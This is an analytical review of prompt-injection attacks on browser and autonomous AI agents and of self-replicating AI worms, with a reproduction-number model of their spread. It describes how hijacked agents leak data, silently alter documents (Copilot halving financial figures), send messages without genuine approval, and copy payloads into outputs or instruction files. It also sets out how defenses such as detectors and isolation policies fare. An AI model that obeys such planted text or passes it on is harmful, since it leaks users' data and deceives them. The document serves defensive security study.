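Developers try to train models to ignore payloads. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o-mini and o1 to rank the user's instructions above a webpage's, but in WASP both models still often began to follow the payload, especially o1. They did so more often than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o ran in different software, so the comparison doesn't show that the training made the models more vulnerable.

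Later models resist these attacks better in some comparisons. On the same Reddit pages in BrowserOS, hand-written payloads succeeded in about 56% of runs with o3 and about 20% with GPT-5.4. Training against injection may not explain the whole improvement, because the newer model also differs in many other ways.

The software around the model can matter just as much. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in three browser agents. It posted a user's insurance data on a Reddit page in 81% of runs in SeeAct, an older agent, 67% in VisualWebArena and 7% in BrowserOS. They suggest that stronger safeguards in newer products may explain such gaps, and note that BrowserOS includes a warning about prompt injection in its standing instructions to the model. Such a warning is easy to add. But the rate in BrowserOS rose from 7% to 53% when the attacker could rewrite the payload.

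Shapira and colleagues expect that training a model on examples of attacks would take considerable resources and frequent updates, and that the model would remain vulnerable to new wording. Their attacks succeeded against Operator several times, although OpenAI had trained its model on risks specific to browsing. They also found that Operator was less likely to raise a warning when a payload sounded like advice than when it sounded like an order, which suggests that the model or its monitor had learned to detect a commanding tone.

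A classifier can instead inspect the page and warn about payloads before the agent acts. Wang and colleagues tested five of these detectors on 100 pages with payloads and 100 clean pages for each site. The results for GitHub and Reddit were:

| Detector | GitHub: payloads missed | GitHub: clean pages flagged | Reddit: payloads missed | Reddit: clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebSentinel | 0% | 6% | 0% | 27% |
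| WARD | 2% | 47% | 1% | 32% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 25% | 0% | 30% |
| BrowseSafe | 41% | 39% | 61% | 35% |
| DataSentinel | 27% | 85% | 69% | 27% |

BrowseSafe, the detector Perplexity worked on for Comet, missed most of the payloads on Reddit and flagged a third of the clean pages there. WebSentinel missed none on Reddit or GitHub. It raised few false alarms on GitHub but flagged more than a quarter of clean pages on Reddit. At that rate, if one page in 10,000 contained a payload, WebSentinel would flag that page and about 2,700 harmless ones, and users would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

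OpenAI's monitor for Operator did far better in the company's own test, where it missed one attack and raised false alarms at a rate of 34 per 10,000 screens. Part of the gap may be because OpenAI chose both the attacks and the screens, while the other detectors faced payloads written to look like natural parts of a page.

Wang and colleagues reported poor results for WebSentinel and DataSentinel, which some of them had helped to build. That makes the results more credible, but the team was also proposing a different defense, and poor results for other detectors support the case for it.

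### Keeping sites apart

The alternative is to limit what the model can carry from one site to another, even when it has been fooled. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that developers extend the same-origin policy to agents. The firm demonstrated data theft but did not name the affected products, because their makers had declined to take part in coordinated disclosure. Trail of Bits earns money from security audits, including one for Perplexity, though browser makers could carry out its main recommendation themselves.

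Wang and colleagues built a version of this policy called SOPGuard and added it to BrowserOS. Whenever the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the data with the page's origin. When the agent summarizes or combines data, the result inherits the labels of everything that went into it. Before the agent writes a piece of text *x* on page *k*, SOPGuard looks up the set of labels that *x* carries:

O(*x*) = { o(*s*) : data from page *s* went into *x* }

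If O(*x*) contains any origin other than o(*k*), the browser stops and asks the user. A reply on Reddit that includes a passport number from an airline's site carries the airline's label, so the browser would ask before the agent typed it. The check would also cover pages like Rehberger's that capture text before anyone submits it, because it applies to typing.

The hard part is deciding which data went into the text. SOPGuard uses the agent's own model to identify the sources. If it instead treated everything the agent had read as a possible source, every Reddit reply after a visit to the airline would trigger a request. Wang and colleagues scored the model's answers by how much its labels overlapped with the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5.4 and o3 scored at least 0.955 even with data from ten sites. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini was less accurate.

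SOPGuard reduced the leak rate in the benchmark to zero. With it, BrowserOS completed about as many ordinary tasks as before and took 2% to 6% longer. The extra model calls also cost money, but the paper doesn't give an amount.

That is a much better result than any of the detectors achieved, but the zero depends on the user refusing the transfer when the browser asks. The model that works out the sources can also read the payload. Wang and colleagues tried payloads that also aimed to confuse the labeling. Hand-written ones made almost no difference, and rewritten ones raised the leak rate slightly after many more attempts. The researchers concede that someone may find a stronger attack.

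SOPGuard also does little about text that stays on one site. A payload copied from one Reddit comment into another carries only Reddit's label, so the check would let it pass. The policy protects private data, and the payload isn't private.

Google's similar design for Chrome limits the agent to "Agent Origin Sets", which are sites related to the current task. An agent summarizing a Reddit thread would then have no reason to open Gmail. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that it is unclear how Chrome decides which sites are related, or whether a hostile page could influence the decision. This matters because Zenity's attacks worked by making an unrelated site look like part of the task. In the Washington tests, Chrome's agent could still read a frame from another site on the same page. The researchers did not measure how much the design reduces successful attacks.

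Anthropic takes a cruder approach and blocks its Chrome agent from some sensitive sites, such as banks. The block holds whatever instructions a payload contains, but it can't cover every site where a user has something to lose. On the sites it can visit, the extension was the only one of the seven products that could run its own code in a page, and the researchers used this to change a frame from another site. On their project page, Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is the product to be most careful with.

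Firefox was the least vulnerable browser in these tests because its agent had the fewest capabilities. A button sent the page's text, excluding frames, to the model, which could only answer. A payload could still corrupt the summary, but it could not make the browser type, click or post.

The agent's memory complicates every version of this defense. After a series of tests involving a fictional Alice, the Washington researchers asked Comet which animals she liked, and it listed animals from several pages it had visited earlier. Even if a browser keeps two tabs separate, their contents can mix in the agent's memory, and the agent may later treat a false statement from a hostile page as one from the user's bank.

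### Logged-out use and the user's approval

Running the agent logged out limits what a fooled model can reach, though it doesn't make the model harder to fool. In the Washington tests, Atlas in agent mode could see personalized pages and text the user had typed into a page, including a hidden password, only when the user had switched it to logged-in use. The researchers did not compare success rates in the two modes. Those rates wouldn't measure this benefit anyway, since an attack on a logged-out agent may succeed without reaching anything worth taking.

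A logged-out agent is less useful because it can't read the user's mail or answer a message, though it can still look up flights. Logging out removes the agent's access to private data and, on most sites, its ability to post.

When users need the agent in their accounts, most products fall back on asking for confirmation. Zenity Labs worries that people approve these requests without reading them, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research that supports this concern. Their own simple payloads often failed because the agent stopped to ask, so the requests block some attacks. But the researchers were watching for the requests, while the user Shapira describes had gone for coffee.

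## Experiments in which one AI agent infects another

Every attack described so far ended with one hijacked agent. Researchers have also made payloads spread from one AI system to another, but they used email assistants, agents that run continuously and a word processor rather than a person's browser.

### Morris II and the self-replicating prompt

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) introduced the self-replicating prompt in *Here Comes The AI Worm*. It is a payload that includes an instruction to reproduce itself in the system's output. They named their attack Morris II, after a program that spread across the early internet in 1988.

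The prompt has three parts. One part, *j*, persuades the model to obey the rest. Another, *r*, tells it to copy the text into its output. The last, *m*, sets a harmful task, such as collecting private details from the user's other emails. Writing *G* for the model and ‖ for joining pieces of text, the prompt has to satisfy

G(pre₁ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ suf₁) → pre₂ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ p₂ ‖ suf₂

where *pre* and *suf* are harmless surrounding text and *p₂* is whatever the harmful task produced. Since *j*, *r* and *m* all reappear in the output, another model that reads the output should do the same thing again.

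Cohen and his coauthors tested this attack on an email assistant they had built. When a user wants to write or answer an email, the assistant searches the stored mail for related messages and gives them to the model as background. An email containing a malicious prompt can therefore stay in the mailbox until a search retrieves it. The model then copies the prompt into a draft, the user sends the draft, and the recipient's assistant stores it, all without further action by the attacker.

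The team took 100 emails from each of 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company whose mail is public, and added the malicious email to each mailbox. Gemini 1.5 Flash then wrote 3,000 drafts. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails as background, about one in five replies both copied the prompt and leaked private data. The rate was similar when the assistant expanded a draft the user had begun, and lower when it had only a subject line.

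The one-in-five rate is largely because the mailboxes were small. A random selection of 20 emails out of 101 would have included the malicious one about as often. A real mailbox may hold thousands of emails. An attacker can improve the odds by writing about something the victim often discusses. When the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox, it found the malicious email 77.1% of the time if the email opened with Wikipedia's description of Enron, and 19.5% of the time if it opened with a greeting.

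Cohen and colleagues also passed the prompt through 20 simulated hops, giving each draft to the next employee's assistant. They placed the malicious email in the background every time, so this test did not measure whether a search would have found it. The prompt copied itself and leaked data in more than 90% of runs up to the eleventh hop. By the twentieth, the rate was between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails the model had to read. In a comparison of four models, the rate stayed near 100% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

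Nobody sent any of these emails, because the researchers did not want to release a worm. The prompt could change a draft's text but not its recipients. For the attack to spread, a user would also have had to send a draft containing the attacker's text and a list of private details, and anyone who read it first would probably have deleted both.

The team's defense, called the Virtual Donkey, compares what a model reads with what it writes and flags suspicious similarities. It caught every self-replicating prompt in the test and raised false alarms on 1.5% of harmless cases. This kind of check could catch a payload copied between comments on one site, which SOPGuard would allow. It would have less text to compare if an agent posted only a short link to the payload.

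### Agents that share a channel

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one OpenClaw agent could infect another in a shared channel, where agents read each other's messages without a user asking them to. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run continuously on their own machines and connect to messaging services. It keeps its standing instructions in files it can edit and loads at every start.

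The target agent reads a message from an infected agent and stores the payload in its instruction file. When it next starts, it loads the file and carries out the harmful task. The payload also contains a rule that makes the agent pass the payload on when it posts in a shared channel. A browser agent usually has no such file to edit. The nearest equivalent is the memory entry that LayerX planted in ChatGPT.

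The researchers ran 2,250 trials on five models. The infected agent could make up to three attempts on each target, each lasting up to eight turns of conversation. A trial counted as a success only if the target stored the payload, carried it out after a restart and included it in its answer to a routine request. Overall, 63% of trials succeeded.

| Model | Success on the first attempt | Success within three attempts |
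|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% |

A comment on a webpage can't respond to an agent's objections or try a new argument, so even the first column probably overstates how well the same payload would work against a browser agent that reads it once.

The payload could travel as a link to a webpage, an add-on from OpenClaw's marketplace, or text in a message. Add-ons succeeded 82% of the time, text 55% and links 51%. The team also let the infection run for up to five hops in 90 separate chains, apparently using Minimax-M2.5, its default model and the easiest to infect. Add-ons again worked best in these runs, succeeding at 96% of hops, but links (86%) did better than text (74%).

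Text did worst because each model reworded it a little. An order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a peer, and the instructions grew vaguer. A link avoids this problem because every agent passes on the same address. This matters for browser agents because the WhatsApp attack on Atlas also kept its payload on a website.

The agents ran the real OpenClaw software, but all on one computer, with a relay standing in for the messaging services. A script infected the first agent. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread and lower success per hop in real channels, where other conversation competes for an agent's attention, people may notice odd requests, and platforms may filter messages. Their forecast of an epidemic among 40,000 agents assumes that each agent contacts five others per cycle, a number they chose rather than measured.

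The researchers tested three kinds of defense on four of the models. Security rules written into the agent's instructions, taken from what OpenClaw users recommend to each other, cut the success rate from 65% to 37% at best. Limiting which commands the agent could run stopped the harmful task every time, but agents still stored the payload in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, which an operator who checked only for damage would have missed.

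The third defense, a sandbox that discards the agent's file changes when a session ends, reduced every step to zero. OpenClaw already included it as an option, but none of the 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files the researchers found on GitHub had it turned on. People who publish their settings may not be typical, but this suggests that few users turn the option on.

With some changes, the attack also worked on Hermes Agent, a separately developed program, in 57% of 60 trials. The same kind of attack had succeeded in 91% of trials on OpenClaw. Hermes scans add-ons before installing them and loads their full text only when needed, and both features seem to have helped it resist the attack.

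### Files that agents reread on a schedule

An infected OpenClaw agent passed the payload on when something prompted it to post. The attack in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) used a timer instead, so it needed no human request after the first message. Some agents keep a file of pending tasks and check it at regular intervals. Such an agent reads an attacker's message in a chat and stores part of it in the file. At the next check, it rereads the file and sends the payload to a shared channel, where another agent reads it.

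The researchers tested three open-source agent frameworks, which they don't name because the developers are still working on fixes. An automated search of the source code found 31 places where an agent could store text that would later reach its model. In 26 of them, the text arrived in the same part of the input as a user's requests. Models obeyed the text more readily there than when it arrived with the standing instructions, though the researchers rate obedience only as "high" and "lower", without giving figures.

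The payload infected a chain of three agents within each framework, and another chain that crossed from one framework to another. Zha and Wang call this three hops because they count each infected agent as a hop. If the attacker's message infected the first agent, the payload passed between agents only twice.

The researchers report a 100% success rate with both models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for single infections and for chains. They do not say how many trials they ran or give a rate for each hop, so the 100% could come from only a few runs. GPT-4o-mini is also an old, small model. The agents were real software connected to services such as Slack and Telegram, but the researchers controlled every account and agent.

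Zha and Wang also used language models to revise payloads until their meaning survived summarizing and paraphrasing. They report an improvement but give no numbers. If the improvement is large, the loss of meaning that shortened AgentWorm's text chains would be a weaker barrier than it looks.

The most useful result for browser agents comes from a test that removed an agent's permissions one at a time. An infected agent without permission to send messages kept the payload but could not spread it, while one without permission to write files could spread the payload but not keep it. A browser agent that can post but cannot edit its own instructions resembles the second case. It would lose the payload at the end of the task, but by then it could already have posted a copy.

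The defense, RTW-A, tracks which files contain text influenced by outsiders and prevents the agent from rereading them while the agent holds powerful permissions. If the agent has just read outside text that it could not avoid, RTW-A blocks risky actions such as sending messages. Zha and Wang prove that no payload can complete the cycle of storing, rereading and acting, provided the software detects every relevant read and treats everything the model writes afterward as suspect. They tested RTW-A on one framework, where it stopped every attack they had demonstrated.

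They say that ordinary work continued normally but publish no measurements of this. A browser agent would be a hard case because it reads strangers' text in almost every task. A strict version of the rule would therefore stop it from answering a comment even when its user had asked it to.

### The Copilot for Word worm

Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, made a payload copy itself from one document to the next through Microsoft's Copilot for Word, a commercial product. He published the attack on 28 July 2026.

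The payload was small white text on a white page. Word removes color and size before it passes a document to Copilot, so Copilot reads text the user can't see. According to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*, one part of the payload made Copilot halve every financial figure in the report it was drafting. The other part made it copy the hidden text into the report, on the pretext of keeping track of sources. Copilot didn't tell the user about either change. The report could then infect whatever someone drafted from it, even after the original file was gone.

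The worm "does not spread on its own", according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*. At each hop, someone has to use Copilot to draft or edit a document with an infected file among the sources. The user doesn't necessarily choose that file, because iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that Copilot can find it by itself while searching the user's OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage. For the worm to reach a colleague's work, someone also has to share the finished document.

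These are everyday office tasks, and none gives the user much chance to notice the payload. In Morris II, a person who checked the draft would have seen the attacker's text, but here the person checks a report that looks clean apart from the figures.

Willison (2026), in *AI Worming through Word*, called the result "full self-replicating worms". The copying justifies the name, but the press reports don't give a success rate or the number of documents in the longest chain. They also don't describe the payload reaching a second person's Copilot, so the whole chain could have been on one person's computer.

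Microsoft responded quickly at each stage but still had no fix when Måløy published his findings (Joos, 2026, *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*). Måløy reported the attack on 6 March, and the company confirmed it on 31 March. In early April, a new version of the editing feature blocked his original wording, but different wording worked. On 14 July, Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to GPT-5.5. By the next day, Måløy had the attack working again, with the newer GPT-5.6. He waited 144 days before publishing, instead of the customary 90, and withheld the payload.

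Microsoft says it blocks malicious instructions at several points, and it advises customers to be careful with unknown content and to review what Copilot produces. A review might catch halved figures but would probably miss white text. Måløy argues that no model can fully solve the problem, because it has to read a text to judge whether the text is an attack, and by then the text may already have influenced the judgment. Before Copilot reads a text, ordinary code could at least remove the parts a person can't see. An attacker could still use visible text, but a reader would have some chance of spotting it.

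### Injections and reposts on Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-style social network for AI agents, many of them running OpenClaw. It opened in January 2026, and *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that it had more than 1.5 million agents a month later. The agents read each other's posts and publish their own without a person in between, so if payloads spread anywhere in public, Moltbook is a likely place. Fortune (2026) warned within days that attacks there could "propagate on a mass scale."

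*Moltbook Risk Assessment* found 506 posts with instructions aimed at AI readers, or 2.6% of the content it examined. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* cites the same number for the site's first 72 hours. One account had written 60 of those posts, and 59 were duplicates. Someone who saw the same payload dozens of times might have mistaken that account's repeated posts for a worm.

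*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, covered 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments over nine days. Prompt injection made up 3.7% of the attacks it identified, and social engineering made up 31.9%. The 3.7% is a share of attacks, not posts, so it can't be compared with the 2.6%. *When Agents Talk* classed 18.28% of posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious, a much broader category than prompt injection.

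These studies counted what agents posted. To learn whether agents would act on such posts, Zenity's researchers published their own, each with a harmless link to a server they controlled. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reports visits from more than 1,000 internet addresses in under a week. In the team's lab tests, agents running GPT-5.2 and Claude models mostly ignored crude injections, while posts that told an interesting story worked much better. An agent might well follow a link as part of ordinary browsing, so the visits don't show that the same agents would have leaked data or posted on command.

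The researchers also noticed other agents republishing variations of their posts, and they link to three examples. This is the closest thing to reseeding that anyone has reported from Moltbook. But Zenity Labs doesn't say how many agents did this, whether the copies kept the link, or whether any agent followed it from a copy. Zenity claims elsewhere that the agents acted "independently", which is hard to know because, as the researchers point out, a human operator can make an agent publish any text word for word.

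No study described here traces a payload on Moltbook from a post to an agent that obeyed it, then to that agent's post, and then to a second hijacked agent. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, which reviews evidence up to 5 August 2026, Matsuoka (2026) warns against treating a controlled worm on real software as evidence of uncontrolled spread on the public internet.

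Moltbook's design may have made it harder for an attack to spread. The site suspended accounts that posted duplicates, for 24 hours the first time and a week after that, so copying a payload exactly could have temporarily stopped an agent from posting. New posts also dropped out of view within about five to ten minutes, while agents checked the site every 30 minutes by default, so an agent on that schedule would have had at most a one-in-three chance of seeing a given post. Tenable, another security company, puts the interval at four hours, which would make the chance much smaller.

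### What starts an agent and who approves its messages

The settings differ most in how much a person has to do before a payload can move on:

| Setting | What starts the agent | Whose text it reads | Who approves what it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris II | A user asks for a draft | People's emails, some drafted by other assistants | The user, by sending the draft |
| AgentWorm | A message in a shared channel | Other agents' messages | Nobody, by default |
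| Autonomous LLM Agent Worms | A timer | Other agents' messages | Nobody |
| Copilot for Word | A user asks for a draft or an edit | Documents, some drafted with Copilot | The user, by sharing the file |
| Moltbook | A timer | Other agents' posts | Nobody for posts, a person for private messages |
| Browser agents | Usually a user's request | Mostly people's text | Often the user, if the agent asks |

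When someone asks Comet to summarize a thread, the agent does that one task and stops. If it posts a payload during the task, no other agent will read it until another person sends one to the same page. On Moltbook, the next agent arrives without a person sending it. Also, most people read Reddit comments and WhatsApp messages themselves, and a payload written for an AI model doesn't affect them, though it may look strange.

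User approval is the least dependable of these differences. Atlas sent its WhatsApp messages without a real answer from its user, and Operator posted a comment after a user told it to finish the job alone. A user can also remove the need for a new request each time by giving an agent a standing job, such as writing a daily LinkedIn post about new research. That agent would read strangers' pages every day and publish posts based on them, much as an agent on Moltbook does.

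## Could hijacked agents spread the text that hijacked them?

An attack spreads among browser agents only if a hijacked agent publishes the malicious text, or a link to it, and another agent then reads and obeys that text. Nobody has reported browser agents completing this sequence. Several attacks completed part of it, stopping at different points.

### Where each attack stopped

The last two rows cover other kinds of agent, for comparison.

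| Case | Where the agent read the payload | What it published | Payload or link included? | Who could read it | Second agent hijacked? | Missing step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, GitHub status | GitHub issue | A profile status, once | None reported | Visitors to the profile | No | Publishing the payload |
| Operator, test travel site | Comment on a page | An embarrassing comment | None reported | Visitors to the test site | No | Publishing the payload |
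| Comet, Reddit | Reddit comment | A reply with an email address and login code | No | Anyone in the thread | No | Publishing the payload |
| ChatGPT, planted memory | Its own stored memory | Nothing | No | Nobody else | No | Publishing anything |
| Atlas, resignation letter | Email | A letter | None reported | The user's CEO | No | Publishing the payload |
| Atlas, WhatsApp | Website linked from an X comment | A message to every contact | Possibly a link | The user's contacts | None reported | Hijacking a second agent |
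| AgentWorm | Shared channel | A message in the channel | Yes | Other agents | Yes | None, in a laboratory |
| Copilot for Word | Document | A new document, if the user shared it | Yes | Anyone with the file | Copilot obeyed again, perhaps for the same user | Reaching another person's agent |

In the Comet attack, Chaikin and Sahib already controlled what the agent wrote and where. Nobody has tested whether they could just as easily have made it post the payload. A self-reproducing payload is longer than a login code and looks more like an attack, so the model might refuse to write it out. The model might also make mistakes when copying it.

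The WhatsApp attack came closest, since the message that Gulf News describes may have included a link to the page with the payload.

Trail of Bits carried out an attack on Instagram that had most of what a malicious message would need to spread on one site. The researchers sent the user a malicious direct message. When the user asked for a summary of the page or the latest message, the agent collected contacts' names or pieces of other conversations. If the agent had a tool for using the page, it could send this data out through Instagram chat. Such an agent reads strangers' messages, can see whom the user knows, and can write to them. Trail of Bits used the agent to steal data and does not report trying to make it pass the message on.

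### Five factors and three examples

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new hijacks that one hijacked agent causes. Multiplying five quantities gives an estimate of it:

R = *n* × *a* × *h* × *w* × *k*

- *n* is the number of new people reached by one post.
- *a* is the share of them who read it through an agent with posting access.
- *h* is the chance that such an agent obeys the payload.
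- *w* is the average number of posts a hijacked agent then gets out.
- *k* is the chance that a copy stays up and still works.

Nobody has measured all five for browser agents, so the values in these examples are illustrative. A message to a whole contact list counts as one post.

| Illustrative example | *n* | *a* | *h* | *w* | *k* | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public comment, lower rates | 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
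| Public comment, higher rates | 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Message to contacts, higher rates | 300 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

In the top row, 50 of the 5,000 readers use an agent that can post, and two or three of those agents would obey. But only about one hijacked agent in five gets a post out, and a fifth of the posts disappear or stop working, which brings the average down to 0.4. A chain like this soon dies. Counting the agent that started it, the expected total is

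1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7 hijacks

Raising *h* to 0.2 and *w* to 0.5 makes R ten times as large. Each hijacked agent then leads to four more hijacked agents on average, so the fifth hop would add 1,024 if there were still enough new readers. Both changes are plausible, since researchers have measured success rates well above 20% for some agents.

For R to reach 1, each post needs 12,500 new readers at the lower rates or 1,250 at the higher rates. Few comments and almost no contact lists reach that many people.

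A chain can end early even if each hijacked agent causes an average of four more hijacks. Suppose half of the hijacked agents publish one post each, the rest publish nothing, and a fifth of the posts fail. Then 60% of hijacked agents cause no further hijacks, and a chain that starts with one of them ends there. *n* also varies enormously, because some people have a few dozen followers and others have millions.

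*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes an experiment in which infections spread unevenly among AI assistants that shared files and other work. The three largest spreaders directly infected 19, 16 and 12 others, each mostly through a single item. One chain of infection included eight assistants. A browser agent with access to a popular account would be the equivalent of a large spreader.

For OpenClaw agents in a shared channel, Zhang and colleagues calculated R more simply, as contacts per cycle times the success rate. They assumed five contacts, which gives an R of 4.2 for the model that was easiest to infect and 2.0 for the hardest. They could leave out *a* and *w* because every reader in their channel is an agent and infected agents pass the payload on without asking. On the open web, those two factors are much of the reason R stays down.

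The formula also treats the factors as fixed and independent, which they aren't. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that single-step benchmarks don't directly give a reproduction number. Repeated contacts and shared causes of failure can both move the threshold. The paper's model gives each pair of agent types its own transmission rate, which would suit browser agents because a payload that hijacks Atlas may fail on Comet. Atlas's 66% leak rate can't be used as *h* either, because that test involved a shorter attack.

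*Behind the Prompt* (2026) tracked how mentions of 47 capabilities spread among 1,818 online communities of agents. Prompt injection came up in 1.5% of posts and had a reproduction number of 1.09, so new communities began mentioning it slightly faster than others stopped. A post warning about prompt injection would count as a mention. The study did not track whether any agent obeyed an injection, so its estimate does not measure how attacks spread.

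### New readers, copies and links

*n* includes only people who have not already come across the payload, so a reply is a poor way to spread it. If Comet's reply on Reddit had contained the payload, later visitors to the thread would have seen it next to the original comment, where their agents would have read the payload anyway. The reply would have helped spread the payload only if a moderator deleted the original and missed the reply, or if the site notified people who had already left.

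To reach many new people, the agent has to post in another thread or message someone. It could fail or ask the user at each extra step, so reaching more people may lower *h* or *w*.

New readers also run out. Friends tend to share contacts, so some people who received the second round of WhatsApp messages would already have received the first. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, R fell below 1 as fewer uninfected assistants remained, and total infections grew at a roughly constant rate.

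A hijacked agent could publish the payload or a link to it. Links survive more hops because rewording a message doesn't change the page it links to. In the chains that Zhang and colleagues ran, links lasted an average of 4.1 hops out of a possible five, while payloads copied as text lasted 3.0.

But every reposted link depends on the same page. If the hosting company takes the page down, or a browser maker blocks its address, all the links stop working at once, and *k* falls to zero even for messages that nobody has deleted. Copies work independently of each other, so someone has to find and remove every one.

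Browser rules can also affect the two differently. Under Trail of Bits' proposed rule, an agent that has read pages from only one site may send requests only to that site, and an agent that has read pages from several may send none. This would have stopped the WhatsApp attack, which needed Atlas to move from X to the researchers' website and then to WhatsApp. It would also stop an agent on Reddit from following a link to an attacker's page. But like SOPGuard, it would not stop the agent from copying one Reddit comment into another.

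An attack can do a lot of harm without spreading. If a million people read one comment under a popular post, with *a* at 0.01 and *h* at 0.05 as in the first example, about 500 agents would obey it. Even if none of them published anything, so that R was zero, that would be more than the 341 hijacked agents that a chain with R = 4 would be expected to produce by its fourth hop. Zenity Labs planted its comments under popular X posts to reach as many people as possible.

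### What holds each factor down

A confirmation request reduces *w*. In the second example, R falls from 4 to 0.8 if *w* drops from 0.5 to 0.1, so a confirmation step that stopped four out of five posts would end growth by itself. The browser's own code would probably have to hold the post until the user clicks, because Atlas's model accepted an answer in the payload as the user's. Users would also have to refuse, which is less likely when the message looks harmless.

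Rate limits work well when each hijacked account has to send many messages, but do little when each needs to post only once. If a messaging service let an account write to only 30 contacts a day, a hijacked agent could reach 30 people on the first day instead of 300. A similar limit would not slow a chain of public comments. MySpace apparently tried a limit of this kind after a worm hit the site in 2005. Varenhorst (2005), in *Re: myspace hack*, told a security mailing list that the site now capped daily friend requests. A daily cap would not stop such a worm, because each victim's browser had sent just one request from the victim's own account. Varenhorst mistakenly thought the attacker had used a script to send a request to every member in turn, which a cap would stop.

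Duplicate detection lowers *k* for exact copies. Moltbook suspended accounts that posted the same thing twice, and a site could extend the check to identical text from different accounts. Zhang and colleagues point out that the rewording that weakens a copied payload also helps it avoid exact matching. A site therefore has to look for similar text, at the risk of flagging people who quote each other. Links are easier to match because the address has to keep working.

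Moderators also lower *k*, but only if they remove a comment before most of its eventual readers have seen it. If half have already seen it, removing it prevents at most half of the hijacks. Moderators may also have no reason to remove a comment that contains only an ordinary-looking link.

Sites can't easily tell an agent's traffic from its user's, and labelling it could reduce *a*, *w* or both. If the browser's code marked every action the agent took, a forum could require its own approval for posts by agents, or show agents a version of the page without strangers' comments. Because no model would decide whether to add the label, a payload could not prevent it by manipulating the agent. But people often want the agent to read the comments that would be hidden. Labelling would also depend on every browser maker adopting it, including those whose customers don't want sites to treat their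 agents differently.

Developers try to lower the remaining factor, *h*, with training and warnings. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of self-spreading ideas among AI agents, researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL found that a one-paragraph warning cut the spread to near zero, according to The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026). But attackers can adapt, and rewritten payloads often got past the warning in BrowserOS.

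*EVOMAL* (2026) applies the same reasoning to coding agents that save reusable skills in a shared library. In its model, a warning in the agent's instructions reduces one factor of the reproduction number, and a gate that quarantines unsigned additions to the library reduces another. The paper includes a proof that the chain dies out with this gate in place. Its model also accounts for the possibility that agents may copy an attacker's original at a different rate from a version written by another agent, which the five-factor formula does not show.

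Because the factors multiply, several weak defenses can together reduce R substantially. Halving *h* and *w* in the second example lowers R from 4 to 1, and any further reduction would make the chain shrink. Defenders can therefore stop an epidemic without a perfect defense against prompt injection, although each user who encounters the original comment still needs one.

### The Samy worm

The closest precedent for this kind of spread is a 2005 prank on MySpace, then one of the most popular sites on the web. It used cross-site scripting, an attack in which a website delivers a stranger's code to its visitors as if it were the site's own. The visitor's browser runs the code, which can then act in the visitor's account. Trail of Bits compares prompt injection through user-written content to stored cross-site scripting, in which the code stays on the page and affects everyone who opens it.

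Samy Kamkar, then 19, found a way past the filter MySpace used to keep code out of profiles. The first version of his code added him as a friend of anyone who viewed his profile while signed in, and put a line on their profile calling him their hero. He told the podcast Darknet Diaries that after a few days almost none of his friends had been affected, because few people visited his page. He then changed the code so that it also copied itself into each visitor's profile.

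Kamkar released the new version just after midnight on 4 October. He had begun with 73 friends, according to a BetaNews article quoted in Granneman's *How to get 1 million MySpace friends*. Thirteen hours after the release he had more than 2,500 new ones, according to Computerworld's *Teen uses worm to boost popularity*, which relied on his own website. He later recalled waking up to 10,000, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. By the time MySpace took the site down, about twenty hours after the release as he remembers it, the total had passed a million. A rise from 2,500 to a million is between eight and nine doublings, so the total must have doubled about once an hour or faster in those last hours.

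Grossman (2007), in *Cross-Site Scripting Worms & Viruses*, compared the Samy worm's first day with those of earlier worms. Code Red infected about 359,000 computers on its first day, and Blaster infected 336,000. Those programs sent themselves to internet addresses more or less blindly, and many addresses led to no computer or to one that wasn't vulnerable. The Samy worm was on a popular site, so every visit was a possible infection. Grossman's company sold website security, but his explanation makes sense, and it would apply equally to a payload in a busy thread.

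Kamkar could not stop the worm once it started spreading. He deleted the code from his own profile, but thousands of other profiles had copies. When members removed him from their friends, MySpace returned them to their own profiles, where the code ran again and added him back. The company had to close the whole site to remove the worm.

The analogy with browser agents is limited because each step of Kamkar's attack worked more reliably. His code ran the same way every time in a browser that accepted it, needed nobody's permission and copied itself exactly. For a signed-in visitor with such a browser, *h*, *w* and *k* were all close to 1. R was therefore not far below the number of new visitors to each infected profile, so two or three visitors were enough for growth. With the higher rates in the examples above, a payload for browser agents would need more than 1,250 new readers per post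 for growth.

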